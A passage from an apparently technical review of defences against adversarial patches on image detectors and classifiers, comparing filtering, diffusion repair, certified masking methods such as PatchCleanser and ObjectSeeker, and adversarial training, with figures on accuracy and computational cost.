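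1. Split the image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels.
2. Pass each block through the autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds it.
3. Compare each rebuilt block with the original. If the average error exceeds a threshold κ₁, mark the whole block.
4. Separately mark every pixel whose own error exceeds a second threshold, κ₂.
5. Fill with grey only the pixels that both tests marked.

The method works only if the autoencoder is bad at rebuilding patches, but an autoencoder trained only on clean blocks tends to copy everything, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore pasted blocks of random noise of different shapes onto clean images and trained the network to output pure noise for them. They call this destructive training. Noise from a different distribution worked about as well, so the network doesn't seem to be learning to recognise one particular kind of noise.

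Combining the two tests corrects errors that each makes alone. The block test covers too much, because it turns a whole block grey even if only a sliver of it is patch, while the pixel test scatters grey dots over harmless edges. On clean INRIA images, YOLOv3's AP@0.5 was 0.961 with no defence, 0.912 with the block test, 0.895 with the pixel test and 0.951 with both.

The choice of thresholds trades accuracy on clean images against protection from patches that create false people. With strict settings (κ₁ = 0.04 and κ₂ = 0.1), YOLOv2's AP@0.5 on clean images was 0.800, and a patch meant to make a person appear never succeeded. With loose settings (0.20 and 0.3), the clean result rose to 0.877, but the detector again reported the false person, with an AP@0.5 of 0.457. A defender concerned mainly with patches that hide people would choose different values from one concerned with patches that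 create false people.

Block size involves a similar choice. Larger blocks hide less of a clean image by mistake but can miss small patches. Against the hiding patch on YOLOv3, blocks of 13 pixels gave an AP@0.5 of 0.837 and blocks of 52 pixels gave 0.736. Lin and colleagues chose the smallest size after finding that effective patches were usually at least a thirtieth of the image's height, but future attacks may use smaller patches.

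On the APRICOT photographs, NutNet failed mainly in poor light. Lin and colleagues consider these failures acceptable because a patch also loses most of its effect in the dark, which is reasonable for printed patches. *DisPatch* shows a daylight example in which NutNet missed a natural-looking patch, and other examples in which it masked harmless areas along with the patch.

Lin and colleagues claim that NutNet increases total inference time by only 8%. They measured speed with six detectors on 1,000 street images from KITTI, a dataset for self-driving research, but they don't name the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 8.6% for NutNet and 5.5% for LGS in one passage and swaps the two figures in a later one, but either overhead would be small.

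NutNet's 8% overhead depends mainly on the speed of the detector, because NutNet does the same work whichever detector follows it. If a detector takes 35 ms, 8% is 2.8 ms. The smallest YOLO26 takes 1.7 ms on a T4, so adding the same 2.8 ms would be an increase of 165%. The combined 4.5 ms would still fit within a frame budget of 33.3 ms, so NutNet's real-time claim is plausible even though the 8% figure may not apply to a modern detector.

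### Grey, black or a repainted background

A constant fill takes almost no computation. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has about 519,000 colour values, and the software either keeps each one or replaces it with a fixed number. A GPU can do this in parallel in a tiny fraction of a millisecond.

Inpainting, which fills the hole with a plausible background, requires another neural network. The network infers from the surroundings what the missing area should contain, such as a jacket and part of a fence, and generates the pixels through many layers of calculation. It usually processes the whole image, so a small hole takes about as long to fill as a large one.

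Lin and colleagues measured the difference by adding an inpainting network, PICNet, to NutNet. The table shows YOLOv2's AP@0.5 on INRIA and the time per image, calculated from the frame rates they report.

| Images | No defence | NutNet, grey fill | NutNet, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.847 in 35.1 ms | 0.868 in 31.9 ms | 0.876 in 62.5 ms |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 0.310 in 27.2 ms | 0.759 in 24.4 ms | 0.803 in 56.5 ms |
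| Natural-looking patch | 0.637 in 29.4 ms | 0.708 in 24.8 ms | 0.729 in 57.8 ms |

Inpainting added 31 to 33 ms, nearly all the time available for each frame at 30 frames per second. It raised AP@0.5 on patched images by about four points on average across the four attacks tested. Most of the benefit came from the grey fill, which is the better choice for live video unless those four points justify a second GPU and the extra delay.

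In the table, YOLOv2 appears to run 10 to 19% faster with NutNet than without it in every test. An extra step can't reduce the work in the detector's network, so something else, perhaps the state of the GPU or the number of boxes, must have affected the timing. That effect was larger than the 8% overhead that Lin and colleagues report, so their figure is less precise than it looks.

Any defence that fills the patch with a constant colour has limited effect when the patch is large. Lin and colleagues enlarged the hiding patch to a height of 0.4 times the diagonal of the person's box, and YOLOv2's AP@0.5 fell to 0.023. NutNet raised it to 0.344, while a plain grey square of the same size gave 0.334. NutNet had therefore removed practically all of the adversarial effect, but the detector still missed most people because too little of them was visible.

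The colour of the fill can affect the detector too. Black blocks can look like televisions, and the transfer experiments by Bayer, Münch and colleagues showed that grey isn't always neutral. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks. This would probably help, but the defence could then no longer be added to an existing detector without retraining it.

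### Segment Anything and diffusion models

A large general-purpose model may recognise patches that were absent from a small model's training data. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for two properties they expect in any patch. The first is semantic independence, meaning that the patch has little to do with its surroundings. The second is spatial heterogeneity, meaning that the patch differs in image quality from the rest of the picture because the two were created separately. PAD then uses the Segment Anything Model, a large network that outlines objects of almost any kind, to find the patch's exact boundary.

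PAD needs no training and places no limit on the number, shape or size of the patches. But in two of the examples in *DisPatch*, it erased only a small part of the patch and the attack succeeded. In others, it found the whole patch but replaced it with black, and Faster R-CNN and SSD detected the black area as an object. In an appearing attack, this replaces one false object with another.

Diffusion models can both locate a patch and repaint it. They are trained to predict the random noise added to a picture. To create a new picture, they start with noise, predict it, subtract some of it, and repeat.

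Diffusion is slow because every step requires a full pass through a large network and needs the result of the previous step. A faster GPU can shorten each pass and a second GPU can handle more images, but neither can run the steps for one image in parallel. If one pass takes 20 ms, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds, 50 steps take one second and five steps take 100 ms. Even five steps take three times the frame budget, not counting the time the detector needs.

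*DisPatch* reduces this time in several ways. Its diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image and uses a sampling method that needs few steps, five by default. It regenerates the whole picture in only two inpainting runs. The software resizes the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares. One run repaints the "white" squares using the "black" ones as context, and the other does the reverse. The two runs can happen in parallel, so only five of the ten passes through the network have to run in sequence.

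The software then combines the repainted squares into one picture, Ĩ, and compares it with the original image, I, at every pixel:

D = √[(R − R̃)² + (G − G̃)² + (B − B̃)²]

R, G and B are the colour values in I, and those with a tilde are the values in Ĩ. A diffusion model trained on normal photographs tends to replace a patch with something more ordinary, so D should be large there. The software blurs D to suppress isolated differences, then uses k-means to split the pixels into two groups, placing each pixel in the group whose average is closer to its value. It treats the group with the larger average as adversarial and takes those pixels from Ĩ. It keeps the other pixels from the original because repainting can also damage real objects.

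The threshold therefore adapts to each image. If the group averages are 0.05 and 0.45, the boundary between them is 0.25. But k-means still makes two groups when there is no patch. On a clean image with averages of 0.02 and 0.10, the boundary would be 0.06, and *DisPatch* would replace harmless pixels that differ only slightly. According to the paper, this is safe because the replacements look normal. Its test results mostly support this. AP@0.5 on clean images rose slightly for all three detectors, but average recall, the share of real objects found under a range of IoU thresholds, fell slightly for all three, from 0.722 to 0.705 for Faster R-CNN.

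Traces of the patch sometimes remain after repainting. Each square of the checkerboard is 16 pixels wide, so a patch 100 pixels wide covers about six squares in each direction. When the model repaints half of these squares, the rest of the patch is still visible as context, and the model may partly continue the pattern. *DisPatch* acknowledges these traces but reports that they no longer fool the detector. In physical tests with YOLOv3 and a printed patch, the attack still succeeded in 17 to 26% of frames, where a person counted as hidden if the detector's confidence was 0.9 or less.

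All these tests used an A100, and the paper plots running time in seconds per image. *DisPatch* can't save time by skipping the repair on frames without a patch, because it has to repaint the whole image before it can tell whether there is one. But additional patches in the same frame require no extra passes.

DIFFender (2024) uses a text-guided diffusion model to find the patch, by looking for areas where the model's output differs unusually, and then uses the same model to restore those areas. Diffbias (2026) also uses a single diffusion model for both tasks, so that each can use information from the other. Sharing a model saves memory, but the system still has to run the denoising steps for each task.

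Simpler filtering needs neither a large model nor an exact mask. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) identifies a feature, or "signature", that existing patches share, and runs the detector on a filtered version of the image. The paper also presents a patch designed to avoid this signature, an early sign that attackers can adapt to such defences.

### Defensive patches

A defence can reveal an attack without finding the patch. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes two kinds of defensive patch, which the software inserts into the image before running the detector. A canary is a pattern that the detector normally reports as an object. If the detector misses the canary, something else in the image is probably suppressing detections. A woodpecker is a pattern designed to counteract an adversarial patch. If a person appears in the results only after the software adds the woodpecker, a patch was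 probably hiding that person.

The test checks the detector's output, so the adversarial patch's appearance matters less. A smooth or natural-looking patch that gets past an entropy filter must still suppress detections to hide a person, and it may hide the canary too. The software also randomizes the defensive patterns, which makes it harder for an attacker to design a patch that hides the person but not the canary.

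The canary's position probably matters. A patch on a shirt may affect only nearby boxes, in which case a canary in the corner of the image would still be detected and give no warning. But a canary placed close to a person could cover part of that person or interfere with the detection. Appearing attacks are harder for a canary to detect, because a patch can add a false object without suppressing anything.

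Processing time depends mainly on how many times the detector has to run. If the software adds one canary to the original frame, a single pass is enough, and inserting the pattern takes no longer than a grey fill. Comparing the results with and without a woodpecker takes two passes, which raises the time from about 12 ms to 24 ms with the largest YOLO26 on a T4. That still fits within the frame budget, but each extra position or pattern adds another 12 ms unless the GPU can process several versions together.

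*DisPatch* criticises these methods because they only raise an alarm and don't restore the missing detection. An alarm may be enough for a camera at a guarded entrance, since a guard can look at the picture. But a car has to act before anyone can check, and an alarm doesn't locate the hidden pedestrian.

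## Defences with a proof, and why they need many passes

A defence that stops every known patch may still fail against the next one. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) notes that Local Gradients Smoothing was ineffective against an attacker who knew the defence and the model. Certified defences avoid this problem because their proofs cover every patch within stated limits, including patches that nobody has designed yet. Their drawback is usually computation, since the strongest run the model dozens of times on each image.

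### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate applies to one image, one defended model and one set of permitted patches. For a classifier, it means that

D(x') = y for every x' in A(x)

where x is the clean image, y its correct label, D the defended classifier, and A(x) the set of images that an attacker could make from x. In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues allowed one square patch in any position, with any pixel values, covering up to 2% of the image. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a patch of 32 by 32, which contains 3,072 colour values. With 256 possible levels for each value, nobody could try every pattern, so the proof has to cover them all without trying them.

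Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have a certificate. PatchCleanser reached 62.1% on ImageNet, and no attacker within the limits can push its accuracy on that test set any lower. Testing against particular attacks provides no such minimum. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's accuracy under one attack was 77.2%, but it fell to 69.9% when the researchers doubled the attack steps and tried ten patch positions instead of one. A better attack within the limits might lower it further, but not below the certified 63.6% for that sample.

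Checking a certificate requires the correct label, so the software can't issue one for a live frame. If live frames resemble the test images, the camera's operator knows roughly what share of them the defence protects, but not which ones. The guarantee also fails if the patch is larger than the proof allows, or if there are two patches and the proof allows only one.

### Small receptive fields

One way to obtain a proof is to limit how many of the network's features a patch can reach. If each feature depends on only a small area of the image, a patch can affect at most

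n = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each row of the feature grid. Here p is the width of the patch, r the width of a receptive field, and s the distance between neighbouring fields, all in pixels. The brackets mean rounding up.

For example, if receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch reaches at most 6 features in each direction, or 36 in total. An image 224 pixels wide gives a 26 × 26 grid of 676 features. Suppose each feature votes for a class, and "dog" beats "cat" by 400 votes to 200. At worst, the patch turns 36 dog votes into cat votes, and dog still wins by 364 to 236. This holds for any patch pattern in any position, so the image has a certificate.

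In this example the winning class needs a lead of more than 72 votes, because each changed vote reduces the lead by two. Allowing for a second patch of the same size raises this threshold to 144, so fewer images can be certified, but it requires no extra passes through the network.

PatchGuard, from 2021, generalised this idea by clipping or masking feature values instead of counting votes. It needs only one pass, but a network that processes the image in small pieces recognises objects less accurately. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, PatchGuard's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 54.6%, compared with 80 to 85% for ordinary classifiers, and its certified accuracy was 26.0%.

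Derandomised smoothing, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi, also uses small regions of the image and voting, but it needs many passes because it runs an ordinary classifier on each region separately and takes the majority label. In the same tests it took 4.74 seconds per image, compared with 12.9 ms for an undefended ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Its certified accuracy was only 14.0%, so the extra passes did not produce a stronger guarantee than PatchGuard's.

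### Double masking

PatchCleanser keeps the ordinary classifier with its large receptive fields and covers parts of the image instead. If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on the result. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence needs a set of masks that covers every possible position.

A 32-pixel patch can occupy 193 positions in each direction, or 37,249 in total. Trying a separate mask for each would take far too long, so PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k masks per direction, the distance s between masks and the mask width m are

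s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

With k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. Neighbouring masks overlap just enough that a patch sticking out of one fits entirely inside another. There are 6 × 6 = 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

One correct answer among 36 isn't enough, because the software can't tell which mask has covered the patch. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second round of masking:

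1. It classifies the image 36 times, once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label and stops.
2. If they differ, it finds the most common label and lists the masks that gave any other label.
3. For each listed mask, it keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, it outputs that label.
4. If no listed mask passes this test, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

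Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a dog as a cat. In the first round, the classifier outputs "cat" for the 35 masks that leave at least part of the patch visible, and "dog" for the one that covers it. PatchCleanser keeps that mask in place and adds the others one at a time. The patch stays hidden, so the label remains "dog" and PatchCleanser outputs it.

To certify an image, the researchers check that the classifier gives the correct label for the clean image under every single mask and every pair of masks. There are 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, so this takes 666 evaluations. If all are correct, no permitted patch can make PatchCleanser output a wrong label, for three reasons:

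- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the patch and gives the correct one.
- A wrong label can't pass the second round. The mask that produced it must have left some of the patch visible, and one of the added masks will cover the patch and change the label back.
- PatchCleanser can't reach step 4 with a wrong label as the most common one. The mask that covers the patch would then be on the list, and its correct label would pass step 3.

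Ordinary use requires fewer passes because the 36 labels usually agree on a clean image. If one mask produces a different label, the defence tests 35 new pairs, for 71 passes in total. With a vision transformer as the classifier, Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 ms per image on an RTX 2080 Ti, compared with 16.7 ms without the defence. The defence therefore took about as long as 40 ordinary passes, which suggests that most images needed only the first round.

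An attacker could try to slow this down with a patch that produces many different labels in the first round. This would trigger many second rounds, up to a total of 666 evaluations if the software reuses results for pairs it has already checked. At 16.7 ms each, they would take 11 seconds. The researchers also describe a variant, challenger masking, which compares masks with different labels in pairs and eliminates one mask each time. It needs at most 71 passes and has the same certified accuracy, but slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

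Using fewer masks reduces the time but weakens the guarantee. With four masks, each has to be 128 pixels wide to leave no gaps, so it hides about a third of the image. The time fell to 78.8 ms, and certified accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 44.3%. Even 78.8 ms is more than twice the time available per frame at 30 frames per second.

Masked passes don't depend on each other, unlike the steps of a diffusion model, so they can run in parallel. With 36 GPUs, the first round could take about as long as one pass, but the total computation would be the same. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some frames of a video, which saves computation but leaves the other frames without a guarantee.

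The number of passes grows quickly with the number of patches. To remove two patches, the first round needs every single mask and every pair of masks, which raises the number of passes from 36 to 666. Certification then has to check 66,711 combinations of up to four masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

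The defence also needs more masks when the patch's shape is unknown. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from long strips to squares, the researchers combined masks for six shapes. Certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch to 49.8%. Overestimating the patch size is less harmful than underestimating it, because larger masks only reduce accuracy, while the proof fails if the patch doesn't fit inside any mask.

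### Why detection is harder to certify

Unlike a classifier, a detector may detect ten people in one image, each with a position, a size and a label. A patch might hide only one of them, so researchers certify each object separately. They report certified recall, the share of real objects for which the guarantee holds.

It is also less clear what counts as a correct result. If a mask hides a person's legs, the detector may draw a box around only the upper body. This box could fail the usual overlap test even though it would be enough to make a car brake. If a mask covers a small object completely, the detector can't find it. The software can't just keep the most common answer either, because a real pedestrian may appear only in the few masked images that hide the patch.

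Small error rates become serious when a robust classifier has to check many places in an image. If it is right 99% of the time at each of 100 locations, and the errors are independent, only 37% of images will be free of errors. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, identify this as one of the two main obstacles to adapting certified classifiers for detection. The other is that protecting single labels doesn't automatically protect a list of boxes.

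They limited their guarantee to hiding attacks, which they consider the most basic threat, so it doesn't cover appearing attacks. They argue that a car can still stop if its detector labels another car as a pedestrian, but not if the detector misses the other car entirely. This is reasonable for braking but less convincing for traffic signs, where the label matters.

### DetectorGuard and its alerts

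DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a robust classifier with small receptive fields, which produces a map of where objects are likely to be. If the map strongly indicates an object where the detector has no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. If the detector has a box where the map shows nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so objects the classifier misses in clean images are still detected.

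For a certified object, the proof guarantees that DetectorGuard either reports a box covering at least part of the object or raises an alert, whatever a single patch within the limits looks like. The label on the box may still be wrong. Because the guarantee allows an alert instead of a box, an attacker can still prevent a normal detection by causing an alert in every frame, which could leave a driverless car unable to continue.

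The method needs only one pass through the detector and one through the classifier. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) put its running time at about twice that of an undefended detector and found false alerts on 2.4% of clean COCO images with the detector YOLOR. At 30 frames per second, that rate would mean about 43 false alerts per minute, though they would probably come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike.

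### ObjectSeeker and its 121 detector passes

ObjectSeeker uses masking but doesn't need to know the size or shape of the patch. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. Any line that doesn't cross the patch has the whole patch on one side, so blanking that side removes it. The 60 lines produce 120 masked images, and ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the original, which makes 121 passes per frame.

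These passes find many boxes for the same object. ObjectSeeker starts with the boxes from the original image and discards any box from a masked image that has more than 60% of its area inside one of them. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap and merges each group into one box. Unlike DetectorGuard, it always produces a result and never raises an alert.

An attacker who knows this rule could create a decoy box in the original image so that ObjectSeeker discards a correct box from a masked one. The proof shows why this can't hide a certified object. Let g be the true box, b a box found in a masked image that contains no part of the patch, and τ the 60% threshold. The object has a certificate if, for every permitted patch, the software can find a box b such that

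(τ|b| − |b outside g|) / |g| > T

where the vertical bars mean area and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. Suppose the object has an area of 100, and b has an area of 50, of which 10 lies outside the object. To get b discarded, a decoy must cover more than 30 of those 50 units. At most 10 of them can lie outside the object, so the decoy must cover more than 20% of the object itself. Either b survives or the decoy marks part of the object with the same class label.

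The defence therefore guarantees that some output box with the right label covers more than a share T of the object. In the main tests T was 0, so a box overlapping only a pedestrian's foot would count. This is much weaker than the usual detection standard, and raising T greatly reduced certified recall when the patch was on the object.

The table gives certified recall for the detector YOLOR against one square patch covering 1% of the image. Both results leave out the class label to make the comparison fair. The researchers set the detectors to find 80% of objects in clean Pascal VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images, so certified recall couldn't exceed those figures.

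| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

ObjectSeeker is clearly better in every case, and it lowered AP@0.5 on clean images by only about one point. But many hiding attacks put the patch on a person's clothing, and when the patch is on the object, the guarantee covers fewer than one object in five on COCO. This is the worst case for the defender, so the share is the same if the attacker may choose any position.

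ObjectSeeker probably makes appearing attacks easier, because the patch remains visible in many of the 121 images. If the patch creates a false box in any of them, ObjectSeeker keeps that box unless it duplicates another.

The computing time depends on the detector's speed. On a T4, 121 passes run one after another would take about 206 ms with the smallest YOLO26 and 1.4 seconds with the largest. Xiang and colleagues found that eight GPUs made ObjectSeeker 6.6 times faster. With further optimisation, they reached 40 ms per image on VOC, or 25 frames per second. That is fast enough for some cameras, but at eight GPUs each, 100 cameras would need 800 GPUs. Xiang and colleagues also found that DetectorGuard gives better protection than ObjectSeeker when total computation must stay below about 20 times that of an undefended detector.

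Defending against two patches makes ObjectSeeker too slow for live video. Its masks must also include all pairs of the original 120, which gives 7,260 masked images. Removing duplicates and masks that hide the whole image leaves 4,590, which the smallest YOLO26 takes nearly eight seconds to process. In a small test on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they were on it.

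### PatchCURE and cheaper passes

Many certified defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, according to *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023; published at a security conference in 2024). Its method reduces the computation by running only part of the network repeatedly. The method is for classifiers and doesn't produce bounding boxes.

PatchCURE splits a classifier into two parts. The early layers run once and have small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a limited area of the features they produce. PatchCURE then applies double masking to those features instead of the image, so only the later layers, which have large receptive fields, run again for each mask. Putting more layers in the first part reduces the computation each mask adds.

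PatchCURE uses ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 main layers that divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel blocks. Normally every block exchanges information with every other. In PatchCURE's early layers, blocks exchange information only within a group, which can be a 32-pixel-wide strip across the whole image or a 32-by-32-pixel square.

The shape of the groups also determines the number of masks. A 224-pixel image has seven strips, and a 32-pixel patch can touch at most two of them. A mask that covers two neighbouring strips has six possible positions, so six masks are enough. Square masks have six positions in each direction, which makes 36 masks, but each hides 8% of the image instead of 29%.

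The table shows results on ImageNet against one patch covering 2% of the image. The GPU was an RTX A4000, a workstation card.

| Classifier | Main layers run only once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defence | 12 | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 | 7.5 ms |
| PatchCURE, strips | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 10.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, strips | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 21.1 ms |
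| PatchCURE, strips | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 32.4 ms |
| PatchCURE, strips | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 | 54.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 | 9.7 ms |
| PatchCURE, squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 433.3 ms |

The fastest version of PatchCURE processes almost as many images per second as the undefended model, although its latency is more than a third higher. It repeats only an averaging step and a small final layer. PatchGuard had similar throughput in these tests, at 177.4 images per second, but its certified accuracy was 18 points lower. When PatchCURE uses squares and repeats every layer, it is essentially PatchCleanser.

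Reducing the number of layers that run only once has little effect on certified accuracy. With strips, cutting these layers from 12 to none raised certified accuracy by 3.6 points and made the classifier nearly ten times slower. Switching from strips to squares then raised it by 13.8 points and made the classifier another ten times slower. The strongest guarantee therefore still depends on running the whole network many times with small masks.

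The fastest versions also stay fast when defending against extra patches, because each additional mask adds little work. Against two patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the version with squares and 12 layers run once had a certified accuracy of 34.9%. It still processed 164.6 images per second, so the steep growth in mask combinations did not visibly slow it. However, this speed test used clean images, and an attack that triggered many second rounds could slow the defence down.

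A guarantee is easier to provide if raising an alert is enough. Xiang and colleagues replaced double masking with Minority Reports, which checks only whether predictions under different masks agree. With either a correct label or an alert counted as success, certified accuracy for the fastest strip version rose from 44.2% to 64.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.7% because the classifier raised alerts on many harmless images.

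Chong Xiang is the first author of the papers on PatchGuard, PatchCleanser, DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker and PatchCURE, so most of these comparisons come from closely connected research teams. This is less of a concern for certified results than for empirical tests, because certified results don't depend on how hard the researchers tried to attack their own defence. The timings depend more on hardware and programming. PatchGuard took 44.2 ms per image in the PatchCleanser paper and 11.5 ms in the PatchCURE paper, on different GPUs.

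### How far the cost has fallen

Certified defences for classifiers now need much less computation. In 2021, users had to choose between the fast but inaccurate PatchGuard and the accurate but slow PatchCleanser. PatchCURE offers moderate protection at nearly normal speed, but PatchCleanser's strongest setting is still much slower. In PatchCURE's tests, the fastest PatchCURE version processed about 90 times as many images per second as that setting.

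*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to multi-label classifiers, which list everything in an image without drawing boxes, a task closer to detection than choosing a single label. The paper builds on PatchCleanser's double masking, which it describes as the best current certified defence for single-label classifiers, and treats the number of masks as a computational budget. One pass through a multi-label classifier scores every class, so the classes could share the first round of masks. The defence still needs many passes, so it broadens what researchers can certify more than it reduces computation.

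There is less evidence of progress for detectors. Faster models such as YOLO26 shorten each of ObjectSeeker's passes, but the defended system still takes about 121 times as long as the detector alone on the same GPU, unless the passes run in parallel. PatchCURE's approach might help, because a detector could also compute its early features once and repeat only the later layers. But the detector would have to produce accurate boxes from features with small receptive fields, and PatchCURE's tests on classifiers don't show whether that would work. It is unclear whether a detector can get ObjectSeeker's level of protection with much less computation.

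## Defences built in by training

Unlike image filters and certified defences, adversarial training adds no computation once the detector is running. Engineers attack the detector with patches during training and teach it to find people and cars despite them. The finished network has the same layers as it would without this training and differs only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each frame needs the same calculations however many patches are in view.

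The attacker's goal and the defender's goal fit into one formula:

θ* = argmin_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(A(δ, x, t)), y) ]

Here f_θ is the detector with weights θ, and y is now the list of true boxes and labels for the training image x. The loss L is large when the detector's output is far from y. As before, A pastes the pattern δ into the image with a random change t. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful patch for the current weights. The outer minimisation finds weights for which even that patch does little damage on average over the training images.

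Adversarial training cannot find the worst patch exactly, so it approximates one with several of the optimisation steps that attackers use. It then holds the patch fixed, adjusts the detector's weights to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of images. Because a better-optimised patch may always exist, adversarial training does not prove that the detector is robust.

In adversarial training, each step of optimising the patch takes about as much computation as one update of the weights. With 10 steps per batch, a training run that normally takes two days would take about 22. The computation grows further because a patch can go in many places and a detector's training images contain many objects. A 2020 method by Rao, Stutz and Schiele, designed for classifiers, tries t alternative positions at each of k steps. Adapted to an image with n objects, it would need n × k × (1 + t) passes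 through the network. For five people, 10 steps and four positions, that is 250 passes before each weight update.

### PBCAT

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, reduced this to one pass per update, however many objects the image contains. Their method does the following:

1. It gives each object's box a 50% chance of receiving a patch and picks a random position near the centre of the box. The patch is a square whose side is 0.28 times the box's diagonal.
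2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where a change in the pixels would affect the loss most. On a person's box of 100 by 250 pixels, these cover about 12% of the area.
3. It adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.
4. It runs the detector forwards and backwards once, and uses the result to update the patch, the noise and the weights together. It repeats this eight times on the same images, so the patch gets stronger without needing passes of its own.

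Training includes the noise because some attackers print a pattern over a whole outfit. Enlarging the square training patches to match did not work. When Li and colleagues doubled the patches' side length, AP@0.5 against the person-hiding patch by Thys and colleagues fell from 78.3 to 63.4, perhaps because the larger patches hid too much of each object for the detector to learn from.

They tested Faster R-CNN against adaptive attacks using that patch and two clothing patterns, AdvTexture and the camouflage-like AdvCaT. The table gives AP@0.5 for people, measured on INRIA photographs for the patch and on rendered scenes for the clothing.

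| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training with faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT's advantage is largest on clothing, where the filters fail almost completely. On the patch it beats the best filter by 13 points. (The paper's text names SAC as the best of the filters, which would make the lead 20 points, but its own table has Jedi ahead.)

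Training with square patches alone left AP@0.5 against the patch at 35.4, slightly worse than with no defence. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8, and selecting the most sensitive small squares raised it to 77.6. The failure of patch-only training is surprising for a defence against patches, and it suggests that a detector trained on one narrow kind of attack learns little about others. PBCAT's training patches are milder than real ones, since they can change a pixel by at most 64 brightness levels.

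The gain varies a lot between detectors. Against the same patch, PBCAT raised AP@0.5 from 2.4 to 56.3 for the transformer DN-DETR, but only from 53.9 to 58.0 for the one-stage detector FCOS. The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing, whom the hardened Faster R-CNN detected in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing usually weakens an attack. That is reasonable up to a point, but the clothes in the videos predate the hardened detector, so they were not designed to beat it.

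Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight RTX 3090 cards, or 352 GPU-hours, compared with 34 hours for training with noise alone. For the other two detectors, PBCAT took 46 to 50% longer than noise alone. The paper describes the training time as comparable to that of standard training but gives no figure for a detector trained without attacks. The operator does this training only once, whereas a filter has to process every frame. On similar hardware, a filter that takes 10 ms per frame would use 352 GPU-hours in about 12 hours if it processed video from 100 cameras at 30 frames per second.

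### KDAT and learning from an undisturbed copy

Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *KDAT*, start from a detector that already works and adjust it with as few as 200 images. They use knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Here both begin as copies of the same detector. The teacher's weights stay fixed and it sees only clean images, while the student sees each image both clean and with patches. For most of what the student has to imitate, the loss has the form

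L = B · d(S(x), T(x)) + (A / n) · Σⱼ d(S(x'ⱼ), T(x))

where S and T are the student's and teacher's responses, x is the clean image, x'ⱼ is one of its n patched versions, and d measures the distance between two responses. A and B set the balance between resisting patches and keeping clean performance.

The student learns to match the teacher's internal features, its class probabilities for corresponding areas of the image, and a signal that depends on the detector, such as objectness in Faster R-CNN. When the student's image contains a patch, the teacher receives the same image with the patch blacked out, because the student has no information about what is behind the patch and should learn to ignore it. The loss also compares the student's boxes with the true ones. If the student becomes better than the teacher on clean images, its own responses to clean images replace the teacher's as the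 target.

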